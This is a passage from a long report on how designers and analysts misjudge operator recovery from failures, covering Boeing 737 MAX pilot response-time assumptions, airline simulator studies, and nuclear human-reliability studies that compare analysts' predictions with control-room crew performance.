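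In a NASA study that the JATR team cites, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 active airline pilots simulated emergencies that airlines regularly use in training, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency came in the way they knew from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. The JATR team adds that the pilots took substantially longer to recognize and react to an event than the FAA's test guidance allowed, even when they expected it.

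Airlines largely test their pilots on familiar versions of emergencies, so an expert who relies on the results to estimate recovery will tend to overestimate how well crews handle unfamiliar versions. Pilots also differ from one another much less in these tests than when something surprises them, which may make the expert too confident in the estimate.

*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, collects response times from several other simulator studies. The table compares some of them with the figures already given.

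| What the pilots had to respond to | Response time |
|---|---|
| Any malfunction, as designers assumed | 4 seconds |
| A command to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, after 40 seconds' warning | Under 2 seconds on average |
| The same kind of command, from an earlier version of the equipment | 1 to 7 seconds |
| An alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Runaway pitch trim in a small aircraft | 10.5 seconds on average |
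| An autopilot that stops a descent the pilot has ordered | 18 seconds on average, among those who responded correctly |

Pilots can respond in under four seconds when a warning has prepared them and the equipment gives instructions. For other alerts that require immediate action, they need two or three seconds to notice the alert, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to begin. The decision takes about half the total time and is the part that gets harder when several alerts sound at once. In eight seconds, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer 2.2 degrees, twice as far as in the four seconds Boeing assumed pilots would take to respond.

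The 18-second average in the last row leaves out most of the participants. Dehais and colleagues instructed 16 pilots to speed up and descend. The automation levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast, and only seven pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed. When the researchers added cues that showed the conflict, all the pilots responded appropriately and faster.

Cardosi and colleagues warn that pilots in a simulator probably perform at their best, and that times measured for one task do not transfer easily to another. Manufacturers sometimes collect such data while developing a system, but they treat it as proprietary and rarely publish it. Outside experts therefore have to rely on a few studies, many of which tested other tasks and other pilots.

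### The argument from airmanship

Some pilots and officials blame the crews more than the assumptions. They think any competent airline pilot should be able to stop a runaway stabilizer, since the procedure is old and pilots are supposed to know it by heart. The Lion Air crew who landed safely showed that the procedure worked. After the first crash, four months before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

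The records give this argument some support. Chandra and colleagues note that both pilots of flight 610 had negative remarks in their training files, and that the Ethiopian crew left out several actions their training called for. They also report that investigators did not fully examine the crew's response. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but objected that the report contained too little about the crew. It argued that the probable cause should also have included the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and inadequate management of engine thrust. The NTSB also faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots properly.

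But whether the pilots made mistakes is a different question from whether Boeing predicted their behaviour correctly. Safety assessors have to predict what pilots will do, including those who are poorly trained or having a bad day. A regulator may be right to blame an airline for training its crews badly, but the assumption that those crews will respond correctly is still false.

Well before the crashes, there were also signs that airline pilots did not reliably know such procedures by heart. In Au's 2005 study with the flight-deck poster, all 16 pilots flew Boeing 737s, and one of the five failures was runaway stabilizer trim. Across the five failures, the pilots commonly left out steps, did them in the wrong order or chose the wrong checklist. A later study by Burian found that one airline expected its pilots to memorise ten items for a runaway stabilizer on the previous generation of 737.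 FAA guidance now recommends no more than three memorised items for any checklist.

### When crews do recover

Pilots have also recovered from failures that nobody had trained them for. In 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 about 2,800 feet above New York. The crew started the checklist for a double engine failure, but it was written for much higher altitudes and they ran out of time to finish it. The captain landed on the Hudson River less than four minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived.

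In 2010, an engine failed violently on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, and damaged many other systems. The crew circled near the airport and worked through the aircraft's warning messages for 50 minutes while new ones kept appearing. They eventually began to doubt the instructions they were getting. They landed an hour and 50 minutes after the failure, and nobody was hurt.

Of the successful cases, Qantas flight 72 in 2008 was the most similar to the 737 MAX crashes. False readings from the same type of sensor, combined with a flaw in the flight control software, made an Airbus A330 drop suddenly twice. Recurring alerts distracted the crew. The captain never diagnosed the problem, but flew by hand using the first officer's displays and the standby instruments, and diverted to the nearest practical airport. Twelve people were seriously injured, but nobody died.

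A crew can therefore recover without finding the cause of a failure if the aircraft remains controllable and they can find instruments to trust. Chandra and colleagues found the same in 20 less serious malfunctions that pilots reported to a NASA database. In nearly every case, the crew could not fix the fault in flight, but they landed safely, usually after diverting or turning back. An analyst who assumes that recovery requires a correct diagnosis may underestimate such crews' chances of recovering.

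However, these successes do not support the assumptions behind MCAS. Boeing counted on pilots to carry out a particular procedure promptly, while the successful crews often had to depart from procedures or use only part of them. The Qantas 32 crew also had time to spend 50 minutes on their messages, while the two 737 MAX flights that crashed lasted about 11 minutes and five minutes. Chandra and colleagues observed that experienced crews made well-timed decisions and that time pressure made good responses harder.

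In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Kathy Abbott of the FAA said that flight crews' expected interventions had in many cases "saved the day". Her statement, which few people would dispute, does not give the proportion of cases in which crews recovered.

### Why accident files cannot supply a failure rate

Crews recovered in three of the five accidents that Chandra and colleagues studied, and the other two were the 737 MAX crashes. This 60% is not an estimate of how often crews recover from serious malfunctions, because the FAA chose the cases as useful examples. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many crews in total faced a comparable malfunction.

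A rough calculation shows how much depends on that number. The working group that found malfunctions to be a threat on 20% of normal flights also found that they were a factor in 15% of the accidents it studied. The JATR team put the recent worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Taking the higher crash rate, the chance of a fatal crash involving a malfunction, on a flight that has one, is about

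0.15 / (2.5 million × 0.20) = 1 in 3.3 million.

Flight crews look almost perfect by this measure partly because most malfunctions don't require a quick response, and many are harmless even if the crew does nothing. If only one malfunction in 10,000 needed prompt action, and all the crashes came from that group, about one in 330 of those urgent cases would end in a fatal crash. The same crashes can therefore support very different estimates of crew performance, depending on which malfunctions an analyst counts. The working group studied only 26 accidents, so its 15% is about four accidents.

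Trends are also hard to interpret without a count of successful recoveries. Two aerospace trade associations reported in 1998 that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but that accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew responded inappropriately were as common per departure as before. If malfunctions per departure halved while the rate of these accidents stayed the same, each malfunction would be twice as likely to lead to such an accident. Roelen and Wever's study of 476 accidents seems to suggest the opposite trend, since inappropriate responses were more common in older aircraft (25%) than in the newest ones (4%). But the study included only accidents, so it left out the malfunctions from which crews recovered.

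Unwanted MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor is known to have occurred on three flights, two of which crashed. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. But a very high recovery rate is doubtful, because if crews recovered 99% of the time, two or more failures in three flights would occur about three times in 10,000.

Investigators examined the successful flight because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight, so the three flights are not a random sample. But even if ten other crews had recovered without anyone recording it, crews would still have failed on two flights out of 13, far more often than a designer could accept for a failure that can destroy an aircraft.

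Researchers can avoid the problem of missing recoveries by giving many crews the same emergency in a simulator. In one study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 20 crews from a major US airline flew each of two emergencies. One was an icing failure at high altitude, similar to the one that preceded the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. As in the 20-driver test, if all 20 crews had coped, the result would have shown only that at least about 86% of such crews would cope. Showing that at least 99.99% would cope would take about 30,000 crews in a row without a failure.

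Simulator tests therefore cannot prove the very high recovery rates that some designs need, but even a small test can expose a bad assumption. If a third of crews fail to recover from a fault, a test with ten crews has a 98% chance of showing at least one failure. Boeing could have run such a test, simulating the faulty sensor and all the alerts it triggered, before the aircraft entered service.

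### What changed after the crashes

The first changes made the 737 MAX depend less on its pilots. The FAA (2022) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabilizer among the safety issues it reviewed. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, normally activates only once each time the angle of attack is too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it with the column alone. These changes give a slow or confused crew a much better chance of surviving a sensor fault, without anyone having to know exactly how slowly crews might respond.

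Changing how designers make assumptions about pilots has proved harder. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could trigger whenever they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop ways to check such assumptions. The JATR team wanted manufacturers to justify the recognition and reaction times they assume for each failure, and test pilots to wait that full time before starting to recover.

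The US Congress took up some of these ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 (excerpted in GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*, 2023). The Act ordered an expert review of the assumptions the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots, including how quickly they respond when a failure sets off several conflicting alerts. It also barred the FAA from approving a new airliner design unless the manufacturer had used realistic response times, based on test data, analysis or another technical method.

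This ban takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations that follow from the expert review, and the FAA decides which regulations are necessary. Under the Act, manufacturers must also take account of the scientific consensus on realistic response times. Just over three years later, Cardosi and colleagues reviewed the literature and found too little on response times for the FAA to apply directly when checking manufacturers' assumptions.

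GAMA, which represents aircraft manufacturers, agreed that designers should check their assumptions about pilots' response times under realistic conditions, including the effect of surprise. It noted that no official guidance explained how to do this and proposed that the industry develop the methods. Manufacturers' help is useful because they have simulators and data, but they also save money when a failure is classified as less severe, which is a reason for someone else to set the standard for passing.

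GAMA also recommended a method for choosing pilots whose experience, training and language resemble those of the pilots who will fly the aircraft. The 2020 Act requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying experience in operational evaluations. Cardosi and colleagues support using airline pilots because professional test pilots are not the best guide to how other pilots will behave.

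They were more doubtful about including pilots from foreign airlines. FAA staff told them that differences in training and culture would make the results harder to interpret, and research suggests that pilots who work in a second language can take longer to respond to malfunctions. But these differences are a reason to include foreign crews when testing an aircraft sold worldwide. Both 737 MAX crashes happened to airlines outside the United States. Leaving such crews out makes test results more consistent, but it doesn't improve predictions of how pilots will respond.

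A small sample is a problem even when the pilots are representative. When the FAA evaluates how much training pilots need for a new aircraft, it usually tests two or three crews along with its own pilots. If three crews all succeed, we can be 95% confident only that at least 37% of all crews would succeed. FAA staff use their own judgment to interpret these tests, and Cardosi and colleagues found that they often had not documented how they reached their decisions. Without such records, nobody can check later whether the judgments were right.

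The FAA's 2024 guidance on system design still lets manufacturers count on the crew to correct some failures. The agency planned to follow it with guidance on response times by the end of 2025. That guidance would improve on the four-second rule only if it tied each response time to a particular failure and its alerts, as the JATR team recommended.

The FAA could also learn from what crews do after an aircraft enters service. Cardosi and colleagues suggest extracting records of pilot performance, with the names removed, from a large FAA database of flight data and safety reports. These records could supply some of the missing recoveries, though the work might be expensive and would have to comply with airlines' data-sharing agreements.

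Cardosi and colleagues reject estimating a probability of pilot error for certification, because pilots vary too much and their performance depends on the situation. Manufacturers interviewed in an earlier study by Mumaw, Billman and Feary did not find such numbers useful either. Designers who count on a correct response are still relying on an estimate, even if they never write it down. Nuclear analysts record their estimates, so others can compare them with what crews do in a simulator.

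## How close do nuclear predictions come to what control room crews do?

In two large studies, researchers compared nuclear analysts' predictions with how licensed crews performed in simulators. The analysts made their predictions without seeing the crews' results. They could usually tell the hard tasks from the easy ones, but many predicted far fewer failures on the hardest tasks than occurred.

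### How the studies worked

The international study used a 2006 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway, in which 14 crews of licensed operators each faced four simulated accidents. Forester, Dang and colleagues describe in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* how 13 teams of analysts, using 13 methods between them, tried to predict the outcome.

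Each team estimated the probability of failure for each task, named the conditions it thought would affect the crews most, and described how it expected events to unfold. The organisers gave every team the same procedures and the same information about the scenarios, the simulator and the crews. Any team could send written questions, and all the teams received the answers. But the analysts could not visit the simulator or interview operators, which they would normally do, and some thought this limited their work.

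*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) dealt with that objection. Nine teams of analysts visited the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant where four crews ran the scenarios on the plant's own training simulator. The analysts interviewed instructors and watched a crew practise a different accident.

At least two teams used each type of method, so the researchers could see how much an estimate depended on who made it. Two teams used ATHEANA, which relies on experts' direct estimates, and two used SPAR-H, which multiplies base error rates. Another two used ASEP, a simplified relative of THERP that estimates the chance of a failed diagnosis mainly from the time available. The remaining three combined decision trees with curves that also relate the chance of failure to the time available.

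The organisers also kept the predictions and the results apart. The experts who reviewed the predictions learned how the crews had done only after they had finished summarising the predictions, and the researchers who analysed the crews' performance did not know what the analysts had predicted. This matters because deciding whether a crew failed can take judgment, and someone who knows the prediction may lean towards it.

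### How often the crews failed

In the type of reactor the crews operated, hot water from the core flows through thin tubes in a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam system, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. If the supply of clean water fails, the generators run dry and the core loses its normal cooling. The crew must then pump water into the reactor system and open relief valves to let the heat out, a step called bleed and feed.

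The table compares the hardest tasks with some of the easier ones. The international results come from *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016).

| Study | Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| International | Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes when its indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| International | The same, when the indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
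| International | Isolate a leaking steam generator after the radiation readings have failed | 7 of 14 |
| International | The same, with working readings and no other complications | 1 of 14 |
| International | Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry, with two level gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| International | The same, with working gauges | 0 of 10 |
| US | Protect the seals of the reactor coolant pumps while many other alarms sound | 4 of 4 |
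| US | Isolate a leaking steam generator within 40 minutes when feedwater hides the leak | 3 of 4 |
| US | Start bleed and feed despite a false flow reading | 0 of 4 |
| US | Isolate a leaking steam generator without complications | 0 of 3 |

On five other tasks in the international study, such as cooling the reactor after a leak, no more than two of the 14 crews failed.

The leaking relief valve shows how much a single misleading indicator can matter. Every crew had five minutes to give the order to shut off the same valve. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the group with the wrong reading would be 1 in 3,432.

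The stuck gauges were harder to detect. The procedure told crews to start bleed and feed when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. Two gauges stayed slightly above 12% even after the generators they monitored had emptied, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started bleed and feed.

In the US pump-seal task, an electrical panel failed and set off many alarms. When the reactor then shut down, the coolant pumps lost the water that cooled their seals. Crews had to stop those pumps and start a small backup pump before the seals reached 230°F (110°C). Bye, Dang and colleagues report in *Overview and Preliminary Results of the U.S. Empirical HRA Study* that the seals took between 7 minutes 23 seconds and 8 minutes 30 seconds to reach that temperature. All four crews noticed the problem and stopped the coolant pumps, three of them in time, but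 none started the backup pump.

### What the analysts had predicted

The pump-seal task gives the clearest comparison. The table shows seven of the nine predictions and, for each, how likely four failures in a row would have been if it were right.

| Method | Predicted chance of failure | Chance that all four crews would fail |
|---|---|---|
| ATHEANA | 0.03 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| ATHEANA | 0.075 | 1 in 32,000 |
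| Decision trees and time curves | 0.12 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Decision trees and time curves | 0.13 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Decision trees and time curves | 0.28 | 1 in 160 |
| ASEP | 0.6 | 1 in 8 |
| ASEP | 1.0 | Certain |

Both SPAR-H teams were also too optimistic, and one put the chance of failure slightly above 0.1. The right-hand column is calculated as if the crews were independent, although they shared a plant and its instructors. But the analysts were predicting how crews at that plant would perform, so they had to account for any weakness the crews shared.

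If crews fail 90% of the time but a risk analysis assumes they fail 3% of the time, the resulting accident will look 30 times rarer than it is.

To decide which predictions were compatible with so few crews, the researchers calculated a range for each failure probability. They began with a distribution that assumes very little, called the Jeffreys prior, and updated it with the results. After *f* failures among *n* crews, the failure probability follows a beta distribution with parameters *f* + ½ and *n* − *f* + ½. Its average is

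(*f* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

If all four crews fail, the average is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. If none fail, it is 0.1, which reflects the small number of crews more than their skill. The researchers therefore compared the predictions with the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leave out 5% at each end.

| US task | Crews that failed | Range compatible with the results | Lowest and highest predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
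| Protect the pump seals | 4 of 4 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 0.03 and 1.0 |
| Isolate the hidden leak | 3 of 4 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 0.01 and 1.0 |
| Isolate the uncomplicated leak | 0 of 3 | 0.0006 to 0.44 | 0.00002 and 0.07 |

For the hidden leak, at least six of the nine teams gave a probability below 0.35. Nearly all predictions for the uncomplicated leak fell inside the compatible range, but that range is so wide that this is weak evidence that they were accurate.

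The international results were similar. Liao and colleagues found that most teams gave their highest failure probabilities to the hardest tube-leak tasks, but many of these were still too low, an underestimation they describe as fairly systematic. For the task with stuck gauges, nearly all the predictions were above 0.1, so the analysts did expect trouble. But based on seven failures in ten, the lower limit for the failure probability was about 0.44, and many of the predictions were below that.

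### How far the analysts disagreed

In the international study, Liao and colleagues set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each task before measuring the spread. The remaining estimates still differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube-leak tasks and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. In the US study, the spread for most tasks was a factor of about 10 to 30.

In the US study, estimates of the chance of failure differed most for the easiest task, isolating a leak without complications. The highest was 3,500 times the lowest. If a plant expects such a leak once in 100 years, the highest estimate implies that a crew would fail to isolate it in time about once in 1,400 years, and the lowest about once in five million years. Three crews succeeded, which is compatible with almost any estimate a nuclear analyst would give for a familiar accident.

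No method in the international study gave consistently more optimistic estimates than the others. A team with the lowest estimate for one task could have one of the highest for another. Regulators therefore cannot correct a method's estimates by multiplying them all by a fixed factor.

Combining the teams' estimates would have removed the extreme values but not the optimism, because adding analysts doesn't correct an error that most of them share. The nine US teams' median estimate of the failure probability was about 0.13 for the pump seals, where every crew failed, and no higher than 0.15 for the hidden leak, where three crews in four missed the deadline.

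Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. The team that gave the hidden leak a failure probability of 0.01 had assumed the leak would begin after the crew had left the emergency procedure for lost feedwater, but in the actual scenario the crews were still working through that procedure when it began. The estimate may have been reasonable for the accident the team had in mind.

Another team was certain that crews would fail to isolate the hidden leak in time, because it had misread the phrase "active loop" in the procedure and concluded that operators would get stuck there. One of the four crews made the same mistake in the simulator. Because of its misreading, the team predicted a failure rate much closer to the observed one than most other teams did.

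Teams could also reach similar numbers for different reasons. For bleed and feed with a false flow reading, two teams using the same software put the chance of failure at 0.01 and 0.03. One attributed about 60% of that chance to crews misunderstanding the situation, and the other attributed 97%. The first estimate would justify improving both the controls and the diagnosis, and the second, working almost entirely on the diagnosis. Forester and colleagues found several such cases and suggest that some of the agreement between teams was accidental.

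### Which tasks the analysts thought were hard

The analysts did better at ranking the tasks by difficulty. All nine US teams gave their lowest failure probability to the uncomplicated leak, and most of their estimates fell as the tasks became easier. The most common mistake was to rate the hidden leak as harder than the pump seals. In the international study, the teams as a group separated the four hardest tube-leak tasks correctly but made little distinction among the five easier ones.

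Identifying the easiest US task took little skill, because crews at the plant practised that accident about every six months. A better test of an analysis is whether it separates tasks that most crews fail from tasks that almost none fail. Some analyses barely did. One SPAR-H team gave a failure probability of 0.11 for the pump seals task, which four crews failed, 0.11 for the hidden leak, which three failed, and 0.07 for the uncomplicated leak, which none failed. A plant manager using these figures would have had little reason to spend more on the pump seals than on the uncomplicated leak.

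The researchers' ranking of the tasks also involved some judgment. With so few crews, a difference of one failure could be luck, so they also counted near misses and the trouble crews had before they succeeded. In the US study, they asked the supervisors who had led the crews to rank the tasks. The three who answered put them in the same order, which also matched the failure counts.

A plant can use a correct ranking to decide what to improve first, but a safety analysis that counts on human action needs the probability of failure. An analyst who correctly ranks the pump-seal task as the hardest of four, but gives it a 13% chance of failure, has still relied on a recovery that did not happen.

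### Crews that missed the deadline and then acted

Analysts could also be too pessimistic. In the accident with stuck gauges, seven of the ten crews had not started bleed and feed when the generators ran dry. The researchers had defined a further failure for these crews as not starting it within the next 25 minutes. All seven started it in time, soon after missing the first deadline.

Many analysts had predicted that a large share of the late crews would continue to fail, but all seven succeeded. That result puts the upper limit on the probability of continued failure at about 0.23, and many of the analysts' estimates were higher. As a group, the analysts also thought that crews were more likely to miss the extended deadline than the original one.

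Much of this pessimism came from how the methods treat dependency between actions. Analysts normally assume that a crew that has failed once is at least as likely to fail again. THERP has a formula for this. If analysts consider the dependency high, they replace the original failure probability *P* with

(1 + *P*) / 2,

which is never less than one half. If each late crew had really had a 50% chance of continuing to fail, all seven would have acted in time only once in 128 such experiments.

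None of the teams allowed for the opposite effect, negative dependence, in which failing first makes a later failure less likely. Liao and colleagues suggest that it may have occurred here. A crew that missed the deadline still needed to take the same step, but it had more time and more signs of trouble. A crew can also miss a deadline because it is slow, and may be about to act when the deadline passes.

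The results show that applying the usual assumption automatically can produce a much higher failure probability than the crews' behaviour supports. The experiment cannot prove that missing the first deadline made later success more likely, because crews that met it had already started bleed and feed, so nobody could observe how they would have done on the second.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an analyst expects 20% of crews to miss the first deadline and 30% of those to miss the second, giving an overall chance of failure of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If that were right, ten crews would all succeed by the second deadline about 54% of the time, so the estimate would seem to fit the observed result. But 70% of the crews missed the first deadline and none of those missed the second, so the analyst would have a plausible total but a poor understanding of how the accident unfolds.

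In the US study, the number of failures on the hidden leak also depends on the deadline. Three of the four crews took longer than 40 minutes to control the leak, but the task was meant to keep a relief valve on the leaking generator from opening, and the valve opened for only one crew. One ATHEANA team had predicted a failure probability of 0.2, which looks too low if failure means taking longer than 40 minutes, but about right if it means the valve opening.

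### Was the test fair to the analysts?

Fourteen crews, let alone four, are too few to test a predicted failure probability for an easy task. If all 14 succeed, the failure probability could still be as high as about 0.13, so the result cannot distinguish a prediction of 0.1 from one of 0.001. The studies therefore do not test most of the low probabilities in an ordinary plant analysis.

Small samples are less of a problem for the hardest tasks, because frequent failures quickly contradict a low estimate. Four failures in four attempts would be nearly impossible if the true failure rate were 3%. Luck can still make the predictions look slightly more optimistic than they were, because the tasks with the most failures will tend to include some where the crews were unlucky. But the researchers designed the complicated scenarios to be difficult before anyone ran them, and the gaps between predicted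 and observed failure rates on the worst tasks are too large to be mainly due to chance.

The researchers also note that the difficult scenarios contained far more complications than a standard risk analysis would include. Most plants will never have two stuck gauges during a loss of feedwater. The failure rates in the table are therefore not estimates of how often crews fail in real accidents, or measures of how safe nuclear plants are.

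But a rare version of an accident can account for much of that accident's risk, as in the ATHEANA calculation with misleading readings. If crews fail 0.3% of the time in the ordinary version and 70% of the time in a complicated version that makes up one accident in 100, they fail about 1% of the time overall. An analyst who puts the failure rate in the complicated version at 10% gets an overall rate of about 0.4%, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

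The success criteria were stricter than plants normally use, partly because the researchers wanted a clear line between success and failure. Crews that missed a time limit often completed the task later and brought the accident under control. This is a good reason not to apply the failure rates directly to a plant. The strict criteria are a weaker defence of the predictions, because the analysts knew them when they estimated how many crews would succeed.

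The studies also covered a narrow range of work. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) notes that its results apply mainly to actions in the control room after a fault inside a plant running at full power. They provide little direct evidence about repairs elsewhere in the plant or the response to an earthquake. Driving and supervising software involve very different conditions, so the failure rates do not apply to those tasks.

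Analysts with better access to the plant were still optimistic. The US analysts spoke to instructors and watched a crew, and their estimates were generally closer together than those in the international study. Forester and colleagues think the visits may have helped, but some analysts had also taken part in the earlier study, and most knew its results. All the methods except ASEP still appeared to underestimate the difficulty of the pump-seal task.

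Feedback on earlier predictions may have helped more. In the international study, the teams first predicted how crews would do on the tube-leak tasks, then saw the results before making predictions for the loss-of-feedwater tasks. The ATHEANA team used the first results to adjust its expectations, and its second set of predictions matched the crews' performance very closely. The other teams' estimates also moved closer together. But the loss-of-feedwater tasks all involved the same action with different time limits, so they may have been easier to analyse.

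### Older tests and newer data

An earlier validation had produced more favourable results. In 1997, Barry Kirwan, a British human factors specialist, published a test of THERP and two other methods, HEART and JHEDI. Thirty practising assessors, ten for each method, estimated 30 human error probabilities for which real data existed. The estimates of 23 assessors correlated significantly with the true values. Overall, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true values, and 38% were within a factor of three.

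A factor of ten in either direction is a generous margin. If people make an error 1% of the time, any estimate from 0.1% to 10% would count as a success. More than a quarter of the estimates still fell outside that margin. Kirwan's assessors tended to be too pessimistic when they were wrong, whereas the analysts in the later studies were too optimistic about the hardest tasks.

These results may be compatible, because Kirwan used errors for which data already existed, while the later researchers designed some of their accidents to mislead the crews. An analyst could easily overestimate how often people make mistakes in ordinary work and underestimate how often a false reading causes them to fail. Kirwan's 72% is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy in an unfamiliar emergency.

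Since these studies, researchers have tried to replace more of the judgment with records of how crews perform. The NRC and the South Texas Project developed a database called SACADA, in which instructors and crews record how well the crews handled each part of a training exercise. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute created a similar system, HuREX, to collect data from simulators. The NRC has used data from both to develop the basis for its current method, IDHEAS-ECA.

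Training records can provide larger samples than a special experiment can. To show with 95% confidence that operators make a particular error less than once in 1,000 attempts, analysts need about 3,000 attempts without that error. No study is likely to recruit 3,000 crews, but operators train regularly and repeat many basic steps in each session, such as reading a gauge or moving to the right page of a procedure. Analysts can use records of this training to check the low error rates that the Halden and South Texas experiments were too small to test.

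The records are less useful for rare combinations of faults. Crews mostly practise accidents their instructors have prepared them for, and they know that something will go wrong during the session. As with airline pilots, good results on familiar exercises may be a poor guide to how crews will handle an unfamiliar failure. A large database can also hide high failure rates on a few difficult tasks. If crews fail 1% of 10,000 ordinary tasks and 70% of ten misleading ones, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%.

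Plants can test the difficult cases by staging them, as both studies did. A few crews would be enough to expose a badly optimistic estimate before a plant relied on it, as with the faulty-sensor test that Boeing could have run.

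## Why do experts misjudge the hard cases?

Nuclear analysts underestimated how often crews would fail the hardest tasks, and Boeing expected pilots to manage a fault that led to a crash on two of the three flights where it occurred. Experts may err because they rarely find out whether their estimates were right, or because they know which failure is coming while the operator does not. They may consider the failure without the alarms and confusion that come with it, or overlook how automation affects the people who supervise it. They may also have a reason to prefer a favourable answer. These explanations predict different errors, so the results from cars, aircraft and nuclear plants can help distinguish them.

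### Too little feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions can be badly wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often right. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

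Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The experts Philip Tetlock studied for about 15 years predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers.

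A safety engineer partly meets the first condition. A single misleading indicator made a large difference to the Halden crews, so there are cues that an expert could learn to use. The second condition is the problem, because an engineer may rate hundreds of faults and never hear how drivers dealt with any of them. Even an engineer who does hear learns little from a handful of cases. Suppose an engineer believes that 99% of drivers can control a fault when only 90% can. If the fault occurs ten times, there is a 35% chance that all ten drivers will control it and the engineer's estimate will look right.

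Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands in between, and so infected them. A safety engineer's judgment can also affect the feedback. If the engineer thinks people will cope badly with a fault, the company may add automatic protection, so nobody has to recover from the fault and the engineer never learns whether the estimate was too pessimistic.

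Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are often expert in only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud poorly. Similarly, an engineer may know exactly how a steering motor fails but not what a surprised driver will do. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers typically resist making judgments outside their competence. This offers some protection, but ISO 26262 requires a controllability rating, so someone has to make the judgment.

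If poor feedback is the cause, experts should do worst on rare failures, disagree with one another and be overconfident. The nuclear results fit this. Estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and the ATHEANA team in the Halden study did much better after seeing the results of its first predictions. That was only one team, though, and feedback does not always help. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and he remained convinced by each new assessment even after statistics had shown that his assessments had almost no value. A lack of feedback also doesn't explain why the errors on hard tasks were mostly optimistic, since an expert who never learns the outcome could be wrong in either direction.

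### Knowing which failure is coming

An analyst estimating how a crew will handle a stuck gauge already knows the gauge is stuck. To predict what the crew will do, the analyst has to imagine not knowing it, and psychologists have found that people are bad at this.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports experiments in which students read short accounts of events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff first told some students that one of the four had happened, though often it had not. This raised the probability they gave that outcome by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was still 9.2 points when he asked other students to answer as if they had not been told, and 8.7 points when students had to guess what uninformed students had answered.

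Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats. Likewise, an analyst who knows the cause of an accident may expect one odd reading to stand out, even though the crew will see it among dozens of others.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The two failed attempts also examined symptoms of depression and may be two reports of the same study.

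Research on the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of judging what less informed people know, is closer to the analyst's problem. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) gave 131 students 40 trivia questions. The students went through the questions three times, each time answering a question, seeing the correct answer, and then estimating how many people would know it without studying. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for other people rose from 53% to 57%, although the correct figure was 44%. They also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

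In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half the questions. They overestimated how many people would know those answers, but they ranked questions by difficulty better when they had seen the answers than when they had not. Similarly, nuclear analysts could usually tell hard tasks from easy ones but expected too many crews to succeed at the hard ones.

If foreknowledge causes the misjudgments, estimates should be most optimistic when the operator's main difficulty is working out what has gone wrong, and fairly accurate when an alarm identifies the fault. But the effects in these experiments are too small to explain the worst nuclear predictions. Half the US teams put the probability of failure on the pump-seal task at about 0.13 or less, and all four crews failed. An error of ten percentage points would explain only a small part of that gap. Foreknowledge might have a larger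 effect in a control room than in a trivia quiz, but nobody in these studies measured it there.

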